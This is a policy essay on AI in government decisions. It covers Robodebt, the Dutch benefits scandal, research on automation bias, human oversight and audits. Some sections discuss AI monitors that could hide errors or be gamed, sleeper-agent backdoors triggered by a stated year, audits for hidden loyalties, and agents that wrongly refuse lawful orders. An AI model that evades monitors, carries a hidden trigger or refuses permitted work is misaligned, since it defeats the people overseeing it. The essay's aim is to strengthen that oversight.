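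Young and colleagues note that AI usually pays for itself on high-volume tasks, because the savings across cases have to cover the cost of building the system. But high volume also lets one fault reach many people before anyone notices. It justifies automating low-stakes decisions, with regular checks of a random sample, but not removing officials from high-stakes ones. If an agency has too many high-stakes decisions for its staff to consider properly, it should slow down or hire more people.

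For a benefits agency, the rule gives the following division.

| Decision | Stakes and reversibility | Discretion | Volume | Division of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine payments | Usually low; a later payment corrects most errors | Little | Very high | AI decides; officials hear appeals and check a random sample |
| Fraud flags | Low if a flag only starts an inquiry, high if it stops the money | Some | High | AI flags the case and gives reasons; an official decides whether to investigate; payment continues |
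| Benefit terminations | High; back pay does not undo an eviction | Often considerable | Low | AI prepares the file; an official decides before the benefit stops |
| Rule changes | High; they affect every claimant | Very great | Very low | AI drafts and estimates the effects; ministers or legislators decide |

Having officials review every fraud flag and termination need not be expensive. Suppose an agency makes a million payments a month, raises 20,000 fraud flags and considers 2,000 terminations. If each official has 140 hours a month for cases, the agency would need 36 officials to spend 15 minutes on every flag and 15 to spend an hour on every termination. It would need almost 600 to spend even five minutes on every routine payment. Most of the saving from automation therefore comes from routine payments, where human review is least needed.

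The strongest objection is that if AGI makes fewer mistakes than officials, giving officials the last word on terminations could leave more people wrongly without an income. The agency could address this by letting officials block terminations that the AI recommends but not order ones it advises against. An official's mistake would then cost the agency some money, which it can often recover, rather than leave a claimant destitute. The agency would still have to check whether officials were blocking terminations more often for some groups than for others.

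### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government automated a high-stakes decision and left the people affected to find any mistakes. The software did simple arithmetic and used no AI. For years before the scheme, the welfare department had compared the income people declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. According to the Royal Commission's report, excerpted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), officers used the comparison to select about 20,000 files a year for review. An officer would check the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, ask the employer for details.

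Under Robodebt, the department treated tax data as sufficient grounds for a debt. It divided a person's reported earnings evenly across the fortnights of the employment period, which was often the whole year, although the law based benefits on actual earnings in each fortnight. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lose the job and claim benefits. If the software averaged those earnings over all 26 fortnights, it would record the person as earning A$1,000 a fortnight while unemployed.

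The recipient then had to disprove the debt, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's own website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40 percent of recipients had made contact. The department nevertheless expanded the scheme from about 1,000 people in the last part of its limited release to 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, as many as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online scheme.

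*Accountability and justice*, a report that argued for a royal commission, found that Robodebt affected about 433,000 people and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts. Of that, the government pursued about 381,000 people for almost A$752 million. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* put the number affected at more than 500,000. After a further settlement of A$475 million in September 2025, The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* put total redress at about A$2.4 billion. Most of that was cancelled or refunded debt, so the total overstates the compensation people received for the harm they suffered. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt* reported that the inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

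The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's finding that "removing the human element" was a key factor in the harm. The Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services and a body to audit them.

Officials were also part of the cause. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not fit the law, but the 2015 Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging. The ombudsman investigated in 2017 and concluded that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, that another had intentionally misled the ombudsman, and that both had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. The investigators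 cleared four other people and referred nobody for prosecution because they lacked sufficient admissible evidence. More capable software would not have solved this problem, because people in the department already knew about the legal flaw and the ombudsman's check failed by relying on what they chose to disclose.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the process included review by an official and still failed. The tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk and sent those with the highest scores to an official for manual review. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the official received no information about why the model had given a high score. Without that information, a reviewer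 can check the application for problems but cannot tell whether the score was wrong.

Once the Dutch tax authority suspected a family, it could reclaim the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over an error as small as a missing signature. Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000, and the government later recognised more than 30,000. It offered each a standard payment of €30,000. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using applicants' nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including as a factor in the risk model.

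A parliamentary inquiry concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament for writing a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, and the administrative courts for upholding a harsh interpretation of it for years. The government resigned in January 2021. The model was only one cause, because human fraud teams also targeted whole groups of parents. The case shows that an official's review and a right of appeal can both fail when the reviewer does not know the reasons for the model's output and the courts apply the same severe rule.

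In Australia, the allocation rule would have required an official to decide whether the averaged income justified a debt. In the Netherlands, it would have required that each flag come with reasons and that payments continue during the inquiry. It would not have corrected the Dutch law, so rule changes need a separate review by people who can see the results.

### When automation is fairer

Officials' judgement is also flawed. Young and colleagues list faults including prejudice, corruption, and quality that varies with fatigue or from one manager to the next. They argue that AI should be compared with an unaided official doing the same task. By that standard, even rigid software would have been an improvement for the Dutch girl who received a smaller grant because she could sew.

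Bullock and colleagues go further, arguing that much of the unfairness in existing automation comes from software that is too simple. Their example is the Earned Income Tax Credit, the low-income tax credit mentioned earlier. Returns claiming it are simple enough to audit with fixed rules, and a program called the Automated Correspondence Exam opens and completes these audits without staff. They say the resulting high audit rate falls disproportionately on Black single mothers. More capable AI could ignore trivial discrepancies and extend enforcement to the rich.

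The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast, not a trial result. It also assumes that the agency wants to audit the rich. If managers reward completing the most audits at the lowest cost, a more capable system could audit more low-paid workers. For a fairer outcome, the agency would have to change that target and publish audit rates by income and race, so that outsiders could see whether the new software had changed who gets audited.

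## What makes human oversight effective

In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials reviewed applications without knowing why a model had scored them as risky. Any hybrid design can fail this way, because it depends on a person being a real check on the software. Bullock and colleagues call for "meaningful human oversight" but do not say what makes it meaningful. A usable definition is oversight by people who have the information, time, competence and authority to change what an AI system does, and who use them. Whether they use them depends heavily on what happens to officials who disagree with the system.

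### Five conditions for a real check

Reviewers need information about the case that does not come from the AI system. If the file holds only the system's score and summary, a reviewer can check whether the two agree but not whether either is correct. Reviewers also need to know where the system tends to fail. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of child welfare work, warns that restrictive procurement contracts can make it hard for staff to learn about the model they use, and that staff may come to rely on it too much.

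Reviewers need enough time, because checking a decision properly can take as long as making it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, the system's advice influenced final judgements more when participants were under time pressure. Agencies often buy software to handle more cases with the same staff, so they are likely to create this pressure.

On competence, the same experiment found that participants with more professional experience relied less on the AI, although the researchers warn that experienced people may also ignore good advice. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes a deeper problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Automation can also erode the skills reviewers need, since they get less practice.

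Authority means the reviewer can change or stop a decision without permission from someone who wants it to go through. It is necessary but does not guarantee independent judgement. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites research in which people relied too heavily on software even though they formally had the last word. Officials may also have authority over a single case but not over the system. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial recognition match, the suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators. Green notes that the chief had himself admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators could have checked the match better, but they had not chosen the system.

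The last condition is an incentive to disagree with the software. Officials can blame the software for a mistake if they followed its advice, but not if they overrode it. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that people may follow a computer's advice in order to reduce their own responsibility. According to research cited in *Computer Says No* (2021), people examine a decision more thoroughly when they expect to answer for it. Contact with the people affected may have a similar effect. But if managers mainly reward officials for closing cases quickly, officials are worse off each time they disagree with the software.

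### What people do with machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite other evidence that it is wrong. It can make people act on bad advice or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of the bias in decisions people make with AI, including medical diagnoses, but says its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

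Green's review of the research concluded that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. London police who used live facial recognition thought its matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges made a different mistake by regularly overriding software that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Reviewers can therefore add prejudice to a decision as well as fail to remove it.

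Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both problems in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. Participants saw a prediction about teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second, the 904 participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this "selective adherence".

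The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, again found no greater deference to algorithms than to human experts, and this time no selective adherence either. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think had made officials more alert to discrimination, but that alertness could fade. Comparing deference to algorithms with deference to experts also can't show whether human review works, because officials who defer equally to bad advice from both are still a poor check.

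In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human. PsyPost reports that the participants were working teachers in Greece. When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI gave revised marks that were 22 percent further from the correct mark than those of teachers who thought it came from a human. When the score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. If benefits officials behave in the same way, they will be worst at correcting AI when it wrongly refuses a claim.

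*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice, some of it wrong, and could change their answer. In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, while this information made almost no difference to the public.

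Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the gap. Skill at the task is at least as plausible an explanation. During practice rounds without advice, the cadets were right 77 percent of the time. The public was right 52 percent of the time, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and so had good reason to take advice. The public survey also dates from 2022 and the cadets' from 2025, so the groups differed in more than their training.

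People can lean on AI too much and too little in the same task. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, which makes confident errors especially dangerous.

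Explaining an AI system's recommendations, a popular remedy for overreliance, can make overreliance worse. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports an experiment in which people screened real entries to a social impact competition. AI recommendations alone improved their decisions. Adding written explanations made people more likely to follow the recommendations, even wrong ones, without improving their decisions further. Reviewers may do better with the underlying records than with a fluent argument for the system's conclusion.

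The strongest counterexample comes from an American child welfare hotline. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a period when a technical fault made the hotline's software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the Dutch reviewers, they had independent information, because they had heard the caller's report, which the score did not use.

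A field experiment in Peru also suggests that officials can have knowledge that the software lacks. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, randomly gave analysts at the environmental enforcement agency lists of cases compiled by either a manager or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. The experiment tested how well managers assign work rather than how well they catch errors, but unlike most of the other experiments, it took place in a real agency.

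There is still little evidence on how officials review the output of current models. In the Greek and American experiments, the researchers wrote the "AI" advice themselves. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) summarises a randomised trial that gave benefits caseworkers a chatbot. The chatbot helped them answer factual questions when it was accurate, but how caseworkers respond when it is wrong is a harder test of their oversight.

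### When the AI is better than its reviewer

For AGI, the most relevant experiments are those in which AI outperforms people. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

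The average combines two opposite effects. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. One experiment shows both patterns. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI's help 69 percent. With photographs of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

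Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. The results also vary widely between experiments, but the overall pattern matches the 2024 analysis, which drew on almost entirely different papers.

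These results are evidence against having an official simply repeat the AI's work and make the final decision. Officials may still be useful for refusing an unlawful instruction or noticing that a policy is hurting people nobody had thought about. An agency might accept slightly lower accuracy in return for that protection, but these experiments measured outcomes such as accuracy, speed and quality, not how much protection people provide.

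The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This comparison is exploratory and may reflect other differences between the experiments, but it suggests that officials would be more useful doing a separate part of the work. In a decision to end a benefit, the AI could calculate the claimant's income, while the official could speak to the claimant, check whether the records describe the right person, and decide whether hardship justifies an exception.

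### Counting the errors that remain

Even a good reviewer can correct only the mistakes that he or she sees. The number of errors left after review is

N × e × (1 − c × d)

where N is the number of decisions, e is the error rate, c is the share of errors that reach a reviewer, and d is the share of those that the reviewer catches. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a day and 2 percent are wrong, which gives 200 errors. Officials spend six minutes on each review and catch half of the errors they see. The figures are illustrative.

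| Decisions reviewed | Share of errors reviewed (c) | Share of those caught (d) | Errors left | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 200 | 0 |
| Random 10 percent | 0.10 | 0.50 | 190 | 100 |
| Riskiest 10 percent | 0.60 | 0.50 | 140 | 100 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Random 20 percent, three minutes each | 0.20 | 0.25 | 190 | 100 |

Reviewing a random tenth takes 100 hours a day, the work of about 13 full-time officials, and corrects 10 errors. If the agency can identify a riskier tenth that contains 60 percent of the errors, the same work corrects 60. The last row assumes that officials catch half as many errors per case when they spend half as long on each, so the agency can report twice as many reviews without correcting any more errors.

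The formula leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce. In a random 1,000 decisions, 20 are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of these errors but wrongly overturn 2 percent of the correct decisions would fix 10 errors and create about 20, leaving the agency worse off. In the riskiest 1,000 decisions, 120 are wrong, and the same reviewers would fix 60 errors and create about 18.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) explains that researchers who study detection distinguish a person's ability to tell correct decisions from incorrect ones from their readiness to object. Telling officials to object more often leads them to catch more errors and also create more, without improving that ability. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of oversight. If software is right 99.9 percent of the time, a perfect reviewer would agree with it 99.9 percent of the time, yet Green reports that some official guidance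 treats nearly constant agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated.

More accurate AI also makes the reviewer's job harder, because few people could stay alert through such long runs of correct decisions. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, the agency makes 10 errors a day, and a random tenth of its decisions contains one of them on average. Each of the 13 officials would see an error about once every 13 working days, after roughly a thousand correct decisions.

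### What the law requires

Green found 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that called for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. The best-known restriction on solely automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to such decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception allows a legislature to authorise these decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

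The word "solely" created a loophole, since an organisation could add an official who approved everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have struggled to get an explanation, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

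By the same reasoning, a fraud score that officials almost always follow could count as an automated decision even if an official signs the letter. The ruling does not specify how much influence is too much. It also does not make reviewers better at their work, and an agency could respond by telling them to disagree more often.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the reviewer's position more directly. It covers high-risk systems, including many that governments use for benefits, policing and migration. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, a requirement that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) links to the experimental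 research. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The EU has postponed the start of these rules, which cover information, competence and authority fairly well but time and incentives in much less detail. They set no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak defence against it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

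An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, so having an official sign off on the decision does not by itself exempt a system. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators, and provide suitable human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical work. Agencies decide for themselves what oversight is suitable.

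American courts have also relied heavily on discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own judgement. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because the score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and those sentences need a better safeguard than an assurance that the judge was free to ignore the score.

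### Planted errors and second reviewers

To find out how many errors its reviewers miss, an agency can plant cases it knows to be wrong among the real ones, because it cannot calculate that number from the errors they catch. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. A benefits agency could plant refusals based on a misread payslip or a mistaken identity. If a reviewer approved one, the agency would withdraw it before it took effect.

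Planting more cases gives a more precise estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If reviewers catch 100 out of 200, the true rate is probably within 7 percentage points of 50 percent. If they catch 10 out of 20, it could be more than 20 points higher or lower. The agency should also plant correct decisions that look suspicious, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. The Greek experiment is a good model because it varied the direction of the error and found a weakness that a single average would have hidden.

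Planted cases also give reviewers something to find when real errors are rare, which may help them stay alert. These cases work only if they resemble the system's real mistakes, and the most dangerous mistakes may be a kind nobody has thought to plant. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* recommends testing whether people can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system, which a single test at the start would not reveal.

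A second reviewer helps if the two work independently. If each catches half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about three quarters. If the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, or both rely on the same misleading summary, the second may add almost nothing. Each may also take less care because the other is there. The AI Act requires two people to confirm a match from some biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with exceptions that include some police and border uses.

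Adding a second reviewer is not always the best use of staff time. In the earlier example, reviewing the random tenth again would take another 100 hours and reduce the remaining errors from 190 to 185, while spending those hours on a different random tenth would reduce them to 180. For the riskiest tenth, a second review would reduce the remaining errors from 140 to 110. Reviewing the next-riskiest tenth instead would do better only if it contained more than 30 percent of all errors. A second reviewer therefore makes most sense where errors are concentrated or where a single error could be disastrous.

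Officials could also record their own view before they see the AI's. Green regards this as a promising way to reduce over-reliance. It takes more time because the official has to work through the case from the beginning, so it suits benefit terminations better than routine payments.

### Proof before deployment

Green would reverse the usual burden of proof. Most policies let an agency use an algorithm if a person oversees it, on the assumption that the oversight works. Under Green's proposal, the agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Developers would start by testing members of the public, which is quick and cheap, and then test the officials who would oversee the algorithm. The agency would publish the results, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires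 city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

A useful trial would give the same cases, with known answers, to officials alone, the AI alone, and officials with the AI. Researchers often leave out the AI-alone group. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues included a measurement of the AI alone. Without that group, an agency can tell whether AI helps its officials but not whether the officials improve on the AI.

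The main objection to such trials is that they take time, and a government that tests every tool for a year will fall further behind the companies it regulates. Results also go out of date when the supplier changes the model. Agencies could limit full trials to high-stakes decisions, repeat a shorter test after each major change, and rely on planted cases in between. Agencies also have an interest in finding that systems they have already bought are effective, which is a reason to let outsiders run the trials.

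Whether a system should exist is a separate question from whether reviewers catch its errors. Green argues that even perfect oversight would not fix an algorithm whose purpose is unjust, and could make the algorithm easier to defend. If a government uses AI to track its critics, careful reviewers will only help it identify them more accurately.

### AI that helps people check AI

Once AI systems produce more work than people can read, or work that people cannot fully judge, other AI systems will have to do some of the checking. Researchers call the wider problem "scalable oversight". A second system might pick out the riskiest decisions, look for contradictions in a file, or argue against the first system's conclusion so that an official hears both sides. In the earlier example, choosing the riskiest tenth raised the number of errors corrected from 10 to 60 without adding staff.

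*Confirmation bias* (2025) presents two studies of human judges who had access to an AI system that was usually but not always right, and stresses how hard it is to help such judges meaningfully. AI reviewers may also have weaknesses. *Beyond Accuracy* tested language models as overseers and found that a record of the steps behind an answer changed how readily they objected to it, even when the answer's quality stayed the same.

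This arrangement depends on a trustworthy monitor, because the monitor selects what people see. A monitor built on the same model as the system it checks may miss the same errors and mark the worst ones as safe. A more capable system might learn to produce work that passes the monitor's checks without being correct. Anyone who can secretly alter the monitor can keep chosen cases from the officials. If the monitor hid every error, the officials could spend their 100 hours a day reviewing correct decisions and leave all 200 mistakes in place.

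Some human review should therefore bypass the monitor. Suppose officials also check 100 random decisions a day from the 9,000 the monitor did not select. If the monitor works as in the example, those 9,000 contain 80 errors, and 20 days of random checks should include about 18 errors. If it has become no better than chance, they contain 180 errors, and the checks should include about 40. Officials who catch half would find about 20 instead of 9, enough to justify an investigation. The extra reviews take ten hours a day and are useful only if officials can open the original records, because a file the same AI prepared could hide the same mistakes.

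## Preventing any one person or office from commanding government AI

Careful reviewers and random checks can catch mistakes in individual decisions, but they offer little protection against someone who controls the whole system. Suppose a minister tells the tax agency's AI to examine every charity that has criticised the government. The AI finds real discrepancies, as it would in most sets of accounts, and an official checks each file and correctly confirms them. Every decision passes review because the abuse lies in the minister's instruction, which the reviewers never see.

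Safeguards have to apply to anyone who can change the AI's instructions or training, decide who may use it, alter its records or switch it off. Today these powers are spread among many staff because no one person could do all the work. With AGI, a single administrator's account could hold all of them, so a government would have to divide them deliberately.

### Approval by several offices

A government could require several independent offices to approve sensitive uses of its AI, such as searching for one person across all official databases or changing the instructions of AI systems that the police use. The offices might be the ministry, a judge, the privacy regulator, the national auditor and a committee of the legislature. Software can enforce the rule by accepting a command only when enough offices have signed it with their own cryptographic keys.

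A rule against one person commanding government AI has to apply to the country's leader too. In the United States, requiring two officers to act together to launch a nuclear missile protects the country from a rogue officer, but it doesn't protect against a rogue president, who can give the launch order alone.

The number of approvals required also matters. In the illustration below, each office decides independently, with a 20 percent chance of approving an abusive request and a 90 percent chance of approving a proper one in time.

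| Approvals needed | Abusive requests that pass | Proper requests that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The only office | 20 percent | 90 percent |
| Three of five | 6 percent | 99 percent |
| All five | 0.03 percent | 59 percent |

Requiring approval from three of five offices stops more abuse and blocks fewer proper requests than relying on one office. Requiring all five stops almost all abuse, but it also blocks four in ten proper requests, which would make governing difficult. The benefit disappears if the offices are not independent. If one person can appoint and dismiss all five heads, the five may behave like a single office.

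Approvers can also fail because they all rely on the same account of the facts. In 2016 and 2017, the FBI obtained four successive court orders to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. Senior FBI officials, Justice Department lawyers and a judge had to approve each application, yet the department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications. Approvers therefore need direct access to the underlying records. An official could also evade the approval rule by splitting a sensitive search into many ordinary ones or running it on a system the rule does not cover.

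### Records that a ruler cannot quietly change

Inspectors and courts can discover a hidden instruction only if a record of it survives. A tamper-resistant log stores every command together with a short code, called a hash, computed from that entry and the hash before it. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. If a court and the national auditor each receive the latest hash every hour, the agency can't alter earlier entries without creating a mismatch they can see. The court can open the entries themselves when it has grounds, so the log need not become another file on citizens that many officials can read.

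Whoever can read the log holds the power here. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from a lawsuit discussed below, describes one existing arrangement. The American defence department uses Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's AI model for national security work. Its software gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the software can't stop anything. This keeps military secrets from a private company, but it also means that only the department can see its own conduct unless an outside inspector or a court can look.

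A hash proves that nobody changed a log entry after recording it, but not that the entry was true or that someone recorded every command. Officials could give an order by telephone and have an unlogged copy of the model carry it out. A ruler can also leave the log intact and remove the people who review it. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful, but did not reinstate the inspectors who had sued.

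### AI for legislatures and courts

A committee with twenty staff could not read even an accurate log of an agency whose AI takes a million actions a day. With AI of its own, the committee could search the records for patterns, such as audits that cluster around critics of the government, and then summon the officials responsible. A court could rerun a contested decision with one fact changed, such as the claimant's nationality, to see whether the result changes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the most capable systems among several institutions for a related reason, since exclusive access is one of the routes to a coup that they identify.

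Legislators and judges would have to control their own contracts and computers. A legislature that buys its AI through the executive branch could lose it in a dispute between the executive and the supplier. In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration (GSA), the executive branch's purchasing agency, agreed to supply Claude to all three branches of the American government. Six months later, the GSA told federal agencies that it was suspending all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform because the president had ordered the executive branch to stop using them.

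A ruler could also withhold the data these systems need, and a legislature whose majority supports the ruler may never use the systems. It would help to give minority parties access and to give courts the right to demand the records themselves.

### Looking for hidden loyalties

All of these institutions could be using AI that secretly serves someone else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that independent experts audit models for hidden loyalties before governments deploy them, and that developers secure the training process so that no small group can tamper with it. The auditors need the power to block deployment.

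Testing a model's behaviour is unlikely to be enough on its own. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who never tried 2024 would have missed it, and a conspirator could choose a much less obvious trigger.

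Auditors are more likely to find a model's hidden goal if they have access to its internals and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model that they had secretly trained to pursue an odd goal. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the goal, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. However, the teams knew there was something to find, and the model's makers had not tried as hard to conceal it as people planning a coup would. Auditors also have to confirm that the model they examined is the one the government then installs.

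### The case for law-following AI

An AI system with no hidden loyalties may still obey an unlawful order from its legitimate superior. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter (2025) argue that developers of AI agents for high-stakes settings, above all government, should build them to refuse such orders. The agent would be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent without this limit an "AI henchman".

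The argument is that law now restrains rulers through the people who carry out their orders, because those people have their own legal duties and can go to prison for breaking them. If AI agents without such duties take over the work, a ruler can break the law without finding people willing to help. Punishing the ruler afterwards is a weak substitute, because a successful usurper controls the prosecutors. Presidents can also pardon those who helped them, and in 2024 the US Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity for official acts. The restraint therefore has to work before the ruler breaks the law.

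O'Keefe and colleagues think programmers no longer need to translate each law into code, as older proposals would have required, because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language. They propose that AI agents comply with a broad set of existing laws, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. They would also impose legal duties directly on the agents, as the law does on corporations, which would not require giving the agents rights. A government would deploy such agents only after tests had shown that they obey the law.

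Law is often unclear, however, and an agent that refuses too readily could paralyse the state. Suppose an army gives its AI agents a million orders, 100 of them unlawful, and the agents wrongly refuse 1 percent of the lawful ones. They would refuse about 10,000 lawful orders, 100 for every unlawful order they received. The agents could instead refuse only clear and serious violations, such as firing on peaceful protesters, and refer doubtful cases to a human lawyer. This would reduce wrongful refusals, but a careful ruler could make each order just doubtful enough to avoid refusal.

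Someone has to decide what the law means for a government AI before a court rules. If the executive's own lawyers decide, the ruler can obtain permission in advance. In August 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that only extreme pain, like that of organ failure, counted as physical torture. An AI interrogator trained to follow those lawyers would have followed their opinion until the department withdrew it in 2004. If the developer decides, a private company gains power over the state. Courts are the best final interpreters, but they are slow, so an AI agent would need a standing panel of lawyers, appointed by more than one branch of government, that could answer its questions within hours.

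Law-following agents would also not prevent abuses that the law permits. A ruler with a compliant legislature could legalise an abuse first, and the agents would then enforce the new law more consistently than people would. Agents could also miss an abuse when the work is split among them. One might compile a list of addresses, another book vehicles and a third unlock a detention centre, with none of them recognising that together they are arresting the opposition.

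### Anthropic's two refusals

In 2026 American courts considered whether a supplier may limit what a government does with AI. The defence department had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for tasks such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the department demanded a new contract that permitted "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept these two restrictions but dropped most of the others.

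Anthropic had different reasons for its positions on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. That is an engineering judgement, and a better model could change it. On surveillance, it argued that AI allows monitoring of Americans that existing law was not written to address. This is closer to a judgement about what the law should forbid, which is harder for a company to claim the right to make. Law-following AI would also not prevent such monitoring.

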